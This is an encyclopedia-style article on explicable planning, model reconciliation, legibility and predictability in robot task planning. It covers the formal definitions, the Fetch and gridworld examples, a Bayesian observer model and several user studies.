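# Explicable planning and model reconciliation explanations

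## What happens when a person and a robot have different models of the robot?

Explicable planning and model reconciliation are two methods for dealing with a robot whose behaviour puzzles the people around it. Both belong to automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. Such a program can find the most efficient way to do a job and still confuse an onlooker, who judges the robot by their own, possibly mistaken, idea of its abilities, goal and surroundings. In explicable planning, the robot behaves as the onlooker expects. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps the plan it calculates to be best and corrects the part of the onlooker's idea that makes the plan look wrong.

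*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example in which a person wants a robot to darken a room. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest option, but a person who doesn't know about that trouble would see no reason for it. The robot's choice is confusing, and most people would object to the broken bulbs even after they understood the cause. This line of research set out to address the confusion.

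Zhang and Sreedharan worked at Arizona State University with Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group laid the foundations of both methods between 2015 and 2017. In most earlier work on explaining plans, the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own state, actions and goals. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this a "soliloquy" in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They argued that it may help an expert who knows the system's internals and is debugging it, but is little use to anyone who understands the task differently. Their examples of the older approach include a 1990 paper by Kambhampati, a co-author of the 2017 paper. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) repeat the objection in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, where they review how robots explain themselves.

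In AI ethics, "explicability" has a different meaning. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) uses it to mean that people can understand how an AI system works and can tell who is responsible for it.

### Planning models

A planning model is a formal description of a task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on the Arizona group's work, uses the standard form M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of statements that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1". A state is the set of those statements that are true at a given moment, and any statement not in the set is false. A is the set of actions, I is the starting state, G lists only the statements that must be true at the end and leaves the rest open, and C gives each action a cost.

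Every action a has preconditions pre(a), the statements that must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, the statements it makes true or false. The robot can perform a in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s. The resulting state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of statements that a makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinite if the plan fails to reach the goal. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost, written C_min(M). The rest of the theory depends on cost being defined relative to a model, since the same sequence of actions can have a low cost in one model and be impossible in another.

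### The robot's model and the human's

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, distinguish three models that a robot needs when it works near a person:

- M^R is the robot's own model, the one it plans with.
- M^H_r is the robot's estimate of the human's task model, meaning what the person can do and is trying to get done.
- M^R_h is the human's mental model of the robot, meaning what the person believes M^R to be.

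Earlier work on "human-aware" planning focused on M^H_r, the robot's estimate of the person's model. A robot in a shared kitchen needs this estimate to stay out of the cook's way, and if the estimate is wrong, the robot may rely on help that the cook cannot give. M^R_h, the person's model of the robot, matters even if the person only watches. Zhang and colleagues described modelling it as one level deeper than the earlier kind, because the robot has to represent how someone else represents the robot. They also warned that the person's model is hidden and can differ from the robot's own model to any degree.

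The person's model of the robot, M^R_h, need not describe what the robot can do. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that the robot can execute the plans that follow from its own model, M^R, whereas M^R_h describes what the person expects of the robot. A plan that is valid in M^R_h may therefore fail when the robot tries to execute it.

The robot has only an approximation of the person's model of it. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) remark in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head", referring to the formal language researchers usually use to write planning models. They represent the person's model, M^R_h, as a copy of the robot's own planning problem, M^R, altered to match what the person seems to believe. It can differ from M^R in the starting state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and cost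 of any action. They also caution that the robot can explain only what M^R contains, and that M^R can be mistaken, so bringing a person's beliefs into line with it does not guarantee that the beliefs become true.

People can have a wrong M^R_h for ordinary reasons. Someone who has never read the manual will rely on a generic notion of robots, which leaves out details a specialist would know. Appearance also plays a part. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), researchers used images of three domestic service robots, ranging from barely to very human-like, and asked participants to describe the robots and give the explanations they would expect from them. The more human the robot looked, the more those explanations referred to mental capacities. Because the study measured expected explanations, it is only indirect evidence of what people think a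 robot can physically do, but it suggests that a person begins to form M^R_h before the robot has moved.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies the separation of models to robots that a user guides one action at a time. The user has a mental model of the world and of the robot's capabilities, and the robot has its own models, including an action model made of preconditions and effects.

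### The Fetch example

The standard example, from Chakraborti and colleagues, is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm mounted on a torso that moves up and down. Its design requires it to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, which a newcomer would not guess.

Suppose Fetch has to carry a block from location 1 to location 2. At the start the robot and the block are both at location 1 and the robot's hand is empty. The person watching knows all this and knows the goal. They go wrong only about the actions:

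| Action | In the robot's model (M^R) | In the human's mental model (M^R_h) |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires the robot to be at the starting place, with its arm tucked and its torso lowered | Requires only that the robot be at the starting place |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

If every action has a cost of 1, the best plan in M^R is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a total cost of 4. Fetch doesn't need a separate crouch action because tucking also lowers the torso so that the arm can rest on the base. In M^R_h, moving does not depend on the arm or the torso, so the person expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, at a total cost of 3.

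| Plan | Cost in M^R | Cost in M^R_h |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 (optimal) | 4 |
| Pick up, move, put down | Infinite, since the move is impossible | 3 (optimal) |

In theory, the shorter plan stops at the second step, but on a real robot the outcome can be worse. If a person driving Fetch skips the tuck because it looks pointless, the robot may lose its balance and fall over. The 2017 paper has a photograph of a Fetch after such an accident, and the caption in the 2021 version mentions its fractured head. Robots of similar build carry the same risk. PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Safety and regulatory reference* warns users not to drive the robot with its arms extended, especially when the torso is extended too.

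### Inexplicability as a cost gap

Chakraborti and colleagues start from the thought that an optimal plan needs no explanation for somebody who has the same model as the planner and reasons equally well. Such a person would have chosen that plan, or one just as cheap. The need for explanation arises when the plan is optimal for the robot but not for the person:

C(π, M^R) = C_min(M^R), but C(π, M^R_h) > C_min(M^R_h).

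The gap, C(π, M^R_h) − C_min(M^R_h), measures how inexplicable the plan is. For Fetch it is 4 − 3 = 1. The person thinks the robot is wasting a step. They don't think its plan will fail, because tucking the arm does no harm in M^R_h.

A gap can also be infinite. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot searching a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on the original blueprint. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects, and the robot's lowest-cost route runs through an opening that the disaster created, where the blueprint shows a wall. The robot's plan is impossible in the commander's model, so its cost there is infinite, and the commander wonders how the robot can go that way.

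A plan can be inexplicable in this sense and still be good. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues mention the surprise of watching a toddler make an optimal chess move. The gap depends on the observer. A technician who knows Fetch would find nothing odd about the tuck, but for a newcomer the same four actions have a gap of 1.

The definition assumes that the person can work out the optimal plan in their own model, which people often cannot do. The 2021 article offers a way to loosen this requirement by accepting any plan whose cost in the human's model is within a small margin of the optimum. Cost is also an imprecise measure of surprise. If two corridors are equally long and the person expects the robot to take the left one, the gap is zero even if the robot takes the right one. The general framework also allows measures that compare the actions in the two plans.

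### Conforming and explaining

A robot that faces such a gap can change its behaviour or change the person's model. To change its behaviour, it looks for a plan that still reaches the goal in M^R but whose cost in M^R_h is at or near C_min(M^R_h). This is called an explicable plan, and it may not be optimal in the robot's own model. To change the person's model, the robot keeps its optimal plan and explains it by offering corrections to M^R_h until the plan makes sense there.

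*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats expected behaviour and spoken explanation as complementary ways to reduce the distance between the robot's model and the user's expectations of the robot. This fits explanation well but expected behaviour less well, because a robot that does what the person expects leaves their beliefs unchanged and only avoids contradicting them.

Some expectations are easier for the robot to meet than others. In the darkened room, the robot can easily switch off the lights and accept the extra effort. In the damaged building, it would have to do a lot of work to clear the rubble and follow the expected route, when it could instead tell the commander about the new opening.

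Fetch cannot close the gap by conforming. The block has to reach location 2, so any valid plan must include picking it up, moving and putting it down. In M^R the robot cannot move until its arm is tucked, and only the tuck action achieves that, so every valid plan has at least four actions. Each of the four also costs 1 in the human's model, where the best plan costs 3, so the gap is always at least 1. The plan with the smallest gap is the one that puzzled the person in the first place. A designer could set the tolerance at one action and call the plan explicable, but the person would still wonder about the tuck and might still skip it when driving the robot.

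Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that conforming "may not always be feasible", and Sreedharan and colleagues write in their book that the human's model can serve only "as a guide, and not as an oracle". An explanation works here because it changes the person's model. Once the person learns that Fetch must tuck its arm before it moves, the best plan in their own model also costs 4, the same as the robot's plan.

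## How does explicability differ from legibility and predictability?

The cost gap describes the surprise of someone who thinks they know the robot's goal and has a good plan for it in mind. A person watching a robot can also be unsure which of several jobs it is doing, or know the job and still have no idea which way the robot will turn next. By 2018 researchers had written algorithms for "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" behaviour, and the meanings of these words overlapped and sometimes conflicted. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, proposed a taxonomy built on what the observer already knows and what they still have to work out:

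- Explicability is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a goal they think they know.
- Predictability is how far the behaviour so far narrows down the ways the robot might finish, again given a goal the observer thinks they know.
- Legibility is how far the behaviour narrows down which goal the robot has. "Transparent" planning is the same thing under another name.

Explicability, predictability and legibility all come in degrees, and Sreedharan and colleagues define a score for each in their book. The explicability score rises as the robot's plan gets closer to the nearest plan the person expects, and the difference in cost is one way to measure that distance. The predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of possible completions in M^R_h, so an opening that leaves two ways to finish scores half as much as one that leaves a single way. The legibility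 score is inversely proportional to the ambiguity among the models that still fit the behaviour, which is most simply measured by counting those models.

### The gridworld example

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid of cells and cannot go backwards.

In the legibility example, three cells are possible goals. All three remain likely during the early steps of an illegible path, whereas a legible path reveals the goal almost immediately.

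In the explicability case, there is one goal, and the observer expects the robot to go straight to it. The robot may prefer another route because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall on the direct one. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so in their model the other route is a pointless detour and therefore inexplicable.

An explicable plan can be unpredictable. For example, an agent may have one goal and several equally short routes to it. The observer would accept any of them, so all are explicable. The first step on one route leaves only one way to finish, but the first step on any of the others leaves two, so the observer can't tell which one the agent will take.

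A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Once the robot with the protruding arm has started its detour, the observer can tell how it will finish, even though they would never have chosen that route. For someone who only wants to keep out of the robot's way, a plan like this may be more useful than an expected route that could branch in two directions.

### Watching a plan and judging it afterwards

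Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish "online" observation, where a person watches the robot carry out the plan, from "offline" observation, where the person considers the plan as a whole. Predictability matters online, because a finished plan leaves nothing to foresee. Before the robot's first move, a plan is predictable only if the observer already expects it, so predictability implies explicability. After a few moves, a plan can be predictable without being explicable. Some planners use this by aiming for "t-predictability", which lets the first t actions be as odd as necessary provided the observer can foresee the rest.

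Legibility also matters most while the robot is still working, because the final state often reveals the goal. It doesn't always, since a goal specifies only some of the facts about that state. If a robot has carried the last cup from the table to the kitchen, its goal may have been to clear the table or to bring the cup to the kitchen.

A person may judge the same plan's explicability differently in the two settings. Its first actions may look senseless until the person sees later ones, or look sensible and then turn out to be pointless. The judgments can differ because people cannot work out every consequence of a plan in advance, and because what they see changes what they believe about the robot. A newcomer who watches Fetch tuck its arm and then drive off may guess that the two actions are connected, which corrects M^R_h without any explanation.

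### Why motion planning can use a simpler observer

Legibility and predictability came to task planning from motion planning, which works out the path of an arm or vehicle through space. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa formalised both in 2013. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, still use the observer from that work, who assumes that the robot moves efficiently. For each possible goal G, this observer works out how much effort the robot has wasted so far if G is where it is going:

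waste(G) = C(start to here) + C_min(here to G) − C_min(start to G).

The observer then gives each goal G a probability proportional to e^(−waste(G)) times its prior probability. Suppose two equally likely goals, A and B, were both 6 units from the start. The robot has travelled 3 units and is now 4 from A and 6 from B. The waste is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 for A and 3 + 6 − 6 = 3 for B, so the observer gives A a probability of about 0.88. A path's legibility is the average probability the observer gives the true goal along the path, with earlier moments counting for more.

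A robot can raise its legibility score by exaggerating its motion, for instance by swinging wide of the wrong goals. Yammanuru and colleagues explain that such a path has to look odd at first, so that the observer searches for a reason, and then make sense once they think of the right goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists exaggerated motion as something that can increase legibility while reducing predictability.

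In that 2026 work, though, predictability means how well a path matches what people expect for a known goal. Motion planners use the word this way, and their sense is closer to explicability in the 2018 taxonomy than to predictability. Early work on task planning also used the terms differently. Zhang and colleagues, who learned both of their measures from labels that people gave to a robot's actions, wrote of motion planning that "legibility there is analogous to predictability in ours". By predictability they meant how easily a person can tell which subtask comes next. Both terms describe an observer foreseeing what the robot is about to do, but the person in Zhang's setting already knows the overall goal, whereas legibility is for someone who does not. Chakraborti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later called its usage "somewhat confusing". They added that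 a person may be able to name the purpose of every action in a plan without having expected that plan.

Motion planners can work with such a simple observer because nearly everyone expects a robot to take a short path, except perhaps when its arm has many joints. Task planning has no comparable default because people have very different ideas of how to do a household job. Two different task plans can even produce the same motions. Some task planners therefore assume that the observer shares the robot's model, and others learn the observer's expectations from human feedback. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will suit any one person.

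### An observer who allows for the unknown

The definitions in the taxonomy are hard to use together because they make different assumptions about the observer. Legibility assumes that the observer is considering several models of the robot, one of which is true. Explicability and predictability assume that the observer has a single model, which for predictability is also the correct one. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) proposes one observer for all three, who holds several models and updates their probabilities as the robot acts.

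One of the models, M^0, stands for "none of the above". It describes a robot that acts at random, so it gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. The observer initially considers M^0 unlikely. If the robot then does something that hardly fits any of the other models, the observer shifts belief to M^0, concluding that the robot may have malfunctioned or may be doing something the observer hasn't thought of.

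Let τ be the actions seen so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model M after seeing them, P(M | τ), is proportional to P(τ | M) × P(M), where P(M) is its probability beforehand. The scores are then proportional to the following quantities:

- Explicability: the sum of P(M | τ) over every model except M^0, which equals 1 − P(M^0 | τ).
- Legibility: the same sum, but only over those models that agree with the robot's real model on whatever it wants to convey, usually its goal.
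- Predictability: the probability, given τ, that the observer assigns to the completion the robot actually has in mind.

Every model that counts towards legibility also counts towards explicability, so behaviour with low explicability must have low legibility too. Explicability doesn't require any of the models to be true, so Sreedharan and colleagues allow that one might call explicable behaviour a white lie.

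Their running example is an office robot that can move down, left and right and never revisits a cell. It is going to deliver coffee. A floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, but accepts that it could have some other task. The robot could open in four ways:

| Opening | Course | What the observer makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | On the best route for both coffee and mail | Explicable, but does not reveal the goal |
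| P2 | On the best route for coffee only | Explicable and legible |
| P3 | Equally bad for both | Neither explicable nor legible, but easy to predict from there on |
| P4 | A roundabout path from which the robot can no longer reach the mail | Legible only if the observer rules out M^0 |

Under the older definition of legibility, the robot would choose P4, because it rules out mail. Suppose that P4 has a probability of 0.0001 if the robot wants coffee and 0 if it wants mail. An observer who considers only those two goals becomes certain that the robot wants coffee, however absurd the path. Now suppose the observer also considers M^0, giving it a prior probability of 0.01 and splitting the rest equally between coffee and mail, and that P4 has a probability of 0.04 under M^0. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.495 × 0.0001, or about 0.00005, for coffee and 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.0004, for M^0.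 The observer is then about 89% sure that M^0, rather than either goal, explains the path.

### Deriving the cost gap

The cost gap is a special case of this account. Suppose the observer has only one ordinary model, M^R_h, besides M^0, and has seen the whole plan π. Write p for the prior probability of M^R_h and ε for the probability that M^0 gives to every plan. Bayes' rule gives

P(M^R_h | π) = p · P(π | M^R_h) / [p · P(π | M^R_h) + (1 − p) · ε].

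Since p and ε are the same for every plan, a plan scores higher exactly when P(π | M^R_h) is higher. For that probability, Sreedharan and colleagues use a "noisy-rational" rule, under which the observer thinks cheap plans more likely than expensive ones but doesn't rule the expensive ones out:

P(π | M^R_h) ∝ e^(−β · C(π, M^R_h)) ∝ e^(−β · [C(π, M^R_h) − C_min(M^R_h)]).

The last step only multiplies by a constant, because the cost of the optimal plan is the same whichever plan the robot chooses. The expression in square brackets is the cost gap, so explicability falls as the gap grows.

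The number β measures how strongly the observer expects the robot to choose an optimal plan. Fetch's plan has a gap of 1, so the observer thinks it 0.37 times as likely as the plan they expected at β = 1, and only 0.05 times as likely at β = 3. As β approaches infinity, the observer rules out every suboptimal plan, so a plan is explicable if and only if it is optimal in M^R_h. At β = 0 all plans are equally likely, as in M^0. In the damaged building the gap is infinite, so the commander puts all their belief in M^0.

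The probabilities of all the plans must add up to 1, so the probability of a detour depends on the other available routes as well as on its gap. If a map has many routes that are nearly as good as the best one, they take up much of the total, and the detour becomes less likely even though its gap is unchanged. An observer should therefore find the same detour more surprising when the robot has passed up many better routes.

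A 2021 conference version by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, uses the same formula for online and offline observation. The robot minimises a weighted sum of P(M^0 | τ) over the steps of its plan. Putting all the weight on the final step gives the offline case, in which only the complete plan matters. Spreading the weight over the steps makes the robot avoid puzzling the observer along the way.

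### Testing the account on people

In the 2020 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues tested three consequences of the account. They showed pictures of the office grid to participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and excluded anyone who failed a check question.

One study tested how nearby alternative plans affect how surprising a robot's path seems. Each participant saw two almost identical maps side by side, one of which allowed more plans to the goal, and rated the robot's path on each from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Of 34 eligible responses, the researchers kept the 22 from people who described a straight line as the plan they expected. The average rating was 8.227 on the map with more plans and 7.591 on the other (p = 0.0401). The difference is in the direction the account implies, but it is only about 0.6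 points and comes from a small sample, after the researchers excluded about a third of the responses.

Another study concerned whether it matters how many models support a path. On the account it should not, because explicability is a sum. One group saw an opening that could lead to either the coffee or the mail, and another saw an opening that could lead only to the coffee. The calculated explicability was almost the same. In the case with two goals, each goal has a prior of 0.445 and allows two equally likely paths, one of which matches the opening, so together they contribute 0.445. M^0 has a prior of 0.01 and about 23 possible paths, nine of which match, so it contributes 0.0039. The result is 0.445/0.4489, or 0.991, against 0.990 for the opening that fits only one goal. (These priors don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change the ratios.)

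After the check, 32 people remained in the group with two goals and 31 in the other. Their average surprise ratings on a seven-point scale were 2.218 and 1.867, respectively, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.4). This is compatible with the account but doesn't prove that the two openings are equally explicable. The study could easily have missed a modest difference because the groups were small and both averages were near the "expected" end of the scale, where there is little room for a difference to show.

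The last study compared legibility with explicability. Each participant saw the start of one robot's path and guessed its goal. In the inexplicable version, the robot had gone so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail, which under the older definition of legibility is strong evidence that it wanted the coffee. Of 30 people, 27 answered that it wanted neither. When the start was explicable, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee.

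This is the clearest of the three results, though the set-up helped produce it. The researchers told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and added a plant and a bin to the map without mentioning them in the instructions, so people had other possible goals to consider. In a room with only two objects, more participants might have concluded that the robot's goal was the coffee. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that cluttered rooms are more realistic, and they recommend that a robot look for legible plans among those that are already fairly explicable.

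### Legible plans in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended legibility to teams, to observers with a limited view and to ordinary planning software. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs of agents that had to meet at each of six food items to collect it. Only the leader knew the order, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. On grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 cells, with 250 runs per team type and grid size, pairs with a legible leader finished at least as quickly as pairs with an optimal leader. A detour that makes the leader's goal clearer can therefore save a team time, although the follower here was a program designed to infer goals, and a person might not infer them as well.

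Yammanuru and colleagues consider a robot watched by both allies and adversaries, each of whom sees only part of its path. Their planner looks for a path that reveals the robot's goal to the allies and hides it from the adversaries, for example by heading towards a decoy while an adversary can see the robot.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) shows how much the three properties can differ when the observer sees little. One simulated maze has three possible goals, and the observer can see the robot only in a single row of cells. A robot that plans for legibility and has the left-hand goal goes to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before finishing, to make the observer more confident about its goal. A robot that plans for explicability crosses the row in the middle, which fits all three goals, and then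 finishes as fast as it can. The paper's definition of explicability reuses the idea of a random model.

In another maze, made up mostly of hidden corridors, a robot that plans for predictability passes through a visible cell early on, so the observer knows which route it has taken. But when the robot was rewarded only when the observer correctly guessed its next action, it could stay in one place forever, repeating "down" while the observer, mistaken about where it was, kept guessing "down". A small penalty for each action fixed this.

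Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, which they wrote for a 2021 workshop, measured how much longer plans become when they are chosen for legibility. A standard planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method then uses the observer's model of the robot to calculate how quickly the observer would recognise the goal from each plan, and picks the most legible plan after a penalty for length. Across nine standard planning problems, with 200 candidates and no penalty, the chosen plans scored on average 1.54 times as high for legibility as the optimal plans and were 2.09 times as long. In some domains they were three to six times as long, because the robot could keep repeating loops of actions that pointed to its goal. A strong penalty brought the length back to the optimum but removed nearly all of the gain in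 legibility.

Neither this method nor the legible planner of Lepers and colleagues includes an unknown model, so their simulated observers never conclude that the robot has broken down. In the 2020 study, 27 people rejected both goals, which suggests that real observers might reach that conclusion when a robot loops or keeps returning to the same cell. Persiani and Hellström left to future work whether their measure matches human judgement.

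## How can a robot produce the behaviour people expect?

To act explicably, a robot has to balance the cost of a plan against how far the plan departs from what the observer expects. Zhang and colleagues expressed this balance as a single objective, and later work has largely kept its form. Among the plans that work in M^R, the robot chooses the plan π that minimises

C(π, M^R) + w · dist(π, π_h),

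where π_h is the plan the observer expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and w is the weight the robot gives to the difference.

The weight determines how much extra effort the robot will accept to look sensible. Suppose that, in the darkened room, breaking the bulbs has a cost of 2 and switching off the lights has a cost of 5, and that their distances from the expected plan are 1 and 0. At w = 2 the totals are 4 and 5, so the robot breaks the bulbs. At w = 4 they are 6 and 5, so it switches off the lights. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving expected behaviour more weight where people work close to robots, as in an assembly warehouse.

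The robot can calculate a plan's cost from its own model. The distance is harder to calculate because it depends on what the human expects. If designers can write down M^R_h, the robot can work out the expected plans and compare its own plan with them. If they can't, the robot can learn to predict how people will react to a plan without building a planning model of their beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues' book calls the first approach "model-based" and the second "model-free".

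### Comparing the robot's plan with the expected one

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, take the model-based approach. They argue that designers can often write M^R_h from the norms of a setting, since people in homes and factories have clear ideas about how a job should be done. The robot then assumes that the observer expects one of the optimal plans in M^R_h.

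The cost gap is one possible distance between plans, but it requires the designer to know what each action costs in the observer's mind. Kulkarni and colleagues instead combine three measures from earlier planning research. Each runs from 0 for plans that match to 1 for plans with nothing in common:

- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans. It is 1 minus the number of actions they share divided by the number that appear in either.
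- Causal link distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true and a following action that needs that fact.
- State sequence distance compares the two plans' states after one action, after two actions and so on, and averages the differences. Any step beyond the end of the shorter plan counts as a difference of 1.

Fetch's plan contains the three actions the newcomer expects plus the tuck, so its action distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

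The action distance and the state sequence distance can disagree. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a self-driving car changes lanes in three sideways steps. An observer expects the car to turn on its indicator and then move over. A car that moves over and then turns on its indicator has performed the same actions, so the action distance is 0, although other drivers would find its behaviour odd. If a state records only the car's position across the road and whether its indicator is on, the two plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three actions and match after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The state sequence distance also has a weakness, because one extra action near the start puts every later state a step behind its counterpart.

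Kulkarni and colleagues therefore used people's judgments to learn how to combine the measures. Participants watched or read the robot's plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers then fitted four types of regression model to estimate this score from the three distances. A random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, fitted best.

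They did this for a simulated car and for a Fetch robot that delivers drinks, parcels and electronic devices:

| | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of M^R_h | Answers from 20 licensed drivers | A domain expert |
| Labelled samples for training | 159 | 40 |
| Variation in scores that the random forest explained | 90% | 75% |
| New problems for testing | 13 | 8 |
| People who rated the test plans | 10 | 9 |
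| Test problems where the explicable plan cost more than the optimal plan | 7 | 8 |

The percentages measure how well the random forest fitted the scores, so the ratings of new plans are better evidence that the method works. In the car study, participants scored the explicable plan higher than the optimal plan on all 13 problems. On six of them the explicable plan was also optimal, so the car only had to choose the right one from several optimal plans. An ordinary planner would not favour the one that signals first.

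The delivery robot always had to give up some efficiency to get better explicability scores. Its most efficient plan carried a cup and an electronic device on the same tray, where the drink might spill. The explicable plan delivered them separately, which took several trips. Participants gave the lowest scores to plans that stacked cups on top of devices. But participants may mark such an action as inexplicable simply because they disapprove of the risk, so these scores could reflect what people want the robot to do as well as what they expect.

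The distances are also approximate. The robot measures them from whichever expected plan is nearest to its own, but the observer may be comparing the robot's plan with a different one. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that the nearest plan is only a stand-in, so the learned distance can only approximate the one people use.

### Why the search cannot stop at the first plan

Kulkarni and colleagues find explicable plans using "reconciliation search". Unlike model reconciliation, this method does not change the observer's beliefs. It builds plans one action at a time, always extending the partial plan with the best predicted explicability, and discards any partial plan whose cost exceeds a fixed limit. It scores a partial plan by comparing it with a plan that reaches the same state in M^R_h, so it has to assume that such a plan exists.

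The search saves each plan that reaches the goal and keeps going, because a plan's score can rise or fall with each new action. Suppose a car has to park on its left. It turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense and the last does not, so the score is 1 after two actions and 2/3 at the end. Another plan that starts with a puzzling action and continues with four sensible ones would score 0 after one action and 4/5 at the end. A search that always extends the plan with the best score so far would finish the worse plan first.

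The search continues until it has covered every loop-free plan within the cost limit, finding better plans along the way. A designer can stop it early and use the best plan found so far. A higher limit gives the search more plans to choose from but also more to check.

The cost limit also changes the objective. In the original formula, w sets how much extra cost the robot will accept for a given reduction in distance. Reconciliation search accepts any plan under the limit and ranks these plans by explicability alone, so the robot may choose a plan that costs as much as the limit allows for a very small gain in explicability.

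### Learning which actions people can label

Zhang and colleagues developed the model-free approach for cases where nobody can write down M^R_h. They start from the psychological idea that people understand behaviour by connecting actions to tasks. For example, when a robot reaches for a cup, closes its gripper and lifts, an onlooker sees it "picking up the cup". The researchers ask people to label each action with any tasks it seems to serve, and to leave the label blank if there are none. The explicability score is the fraction of actions that are labelled.

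Their example is a rover on a grid of nine cells, numbered 0 to 8. The rover has to put a resource into an empty storage area in cell 3 and observe two locations, one of which is cell 0. It starts in cell 5, and the nearest resource is in cell 4. The possible labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". The person labels each action as it happens, without knowing what comes next:

| Rover's action | Label | The person's reasoning |
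|---|---|---|
| Moves from cell 5 to cell 4 | Collect | It is going to fetch the resource |
| Loads the resource | Collect | As expected, and the next task should be to store it |
| Moves from cell 4 to cell 1 | Observe | It should have gone to the storage area, but perhaps it is on its way to observe cell 0 |
| Moves back to cell 4 | (blank) | It is going back and forth for no clear reason |

Three of these four actions have a label, so the score at this point is 0.75.

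Zhang and colleagues then train a conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, to predict the labels. It gives each possible sequence of labels a probability based on how well each label fits the features of its step and how well neighbouring labels go together. The features can include the action, the resulting state, the robot's motion and its distance from people, but the experiments used only the actions and states.

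The robot can use the predicted labels to choose among finished plans or to guide the search for a new one. To guide the search, the planner estimates the remaining steps at each point by solving a simplified version of the problem. The conditional random field labels the steps so far together with the estimated ones, and the planner combines the resulting score with its usual estimate of the remaining cost.

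### The rover simulation and the blocks study

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated rovers, with a program in place of human labellers. To create strange behaviour, they gave each rover extra places to visit that the simulated observer didn't know about. The program left an action unlabelled if it didn't bring the rover closer to the goal the observer knew about, or if it was unclear which task the action served.

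The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. Even so, when the robot used them to choose from 20 candidate plans, its choices were significantly more explicable than random ones, except when each rover had at most one hidden place to visit.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lengths of plans from an ordinary planner with plans from one that used the predictability score, which in this simulation raised explicability as well. They put the extra length at about 10%, though in their six trials the average plan grew by between 0.4% and 12%, about 6.5% overall. They included only problems where the ordinary planner's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85, so these figures apply to cases with room for improvement.

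The method was then tested on a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to pick up, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one test, the robot had to build a three-block tower, and a heavy block stood to one side. The plan that took the least effort was to put the two light blocks on top of the heavy one, although this took more actions. The explicable plan moved the heavy block instead, because an onlooker who didn't know its weight would expect the plan with fewer actions.

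The training set came from 23 problems, whose plans the researchers wrote and labelled themselves. They turned these into about 15,000 samples by swapping the names of the blocks, but this added no new situations. The optimal plan differed from the most explicable one in only four of the 23 problems.

For the test, 13 people recruited on campus watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems, once with each kind of plan. They labelled every action and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10:

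| | Cost-optimal plans | Explicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average explicability score from the labels | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Average rating out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

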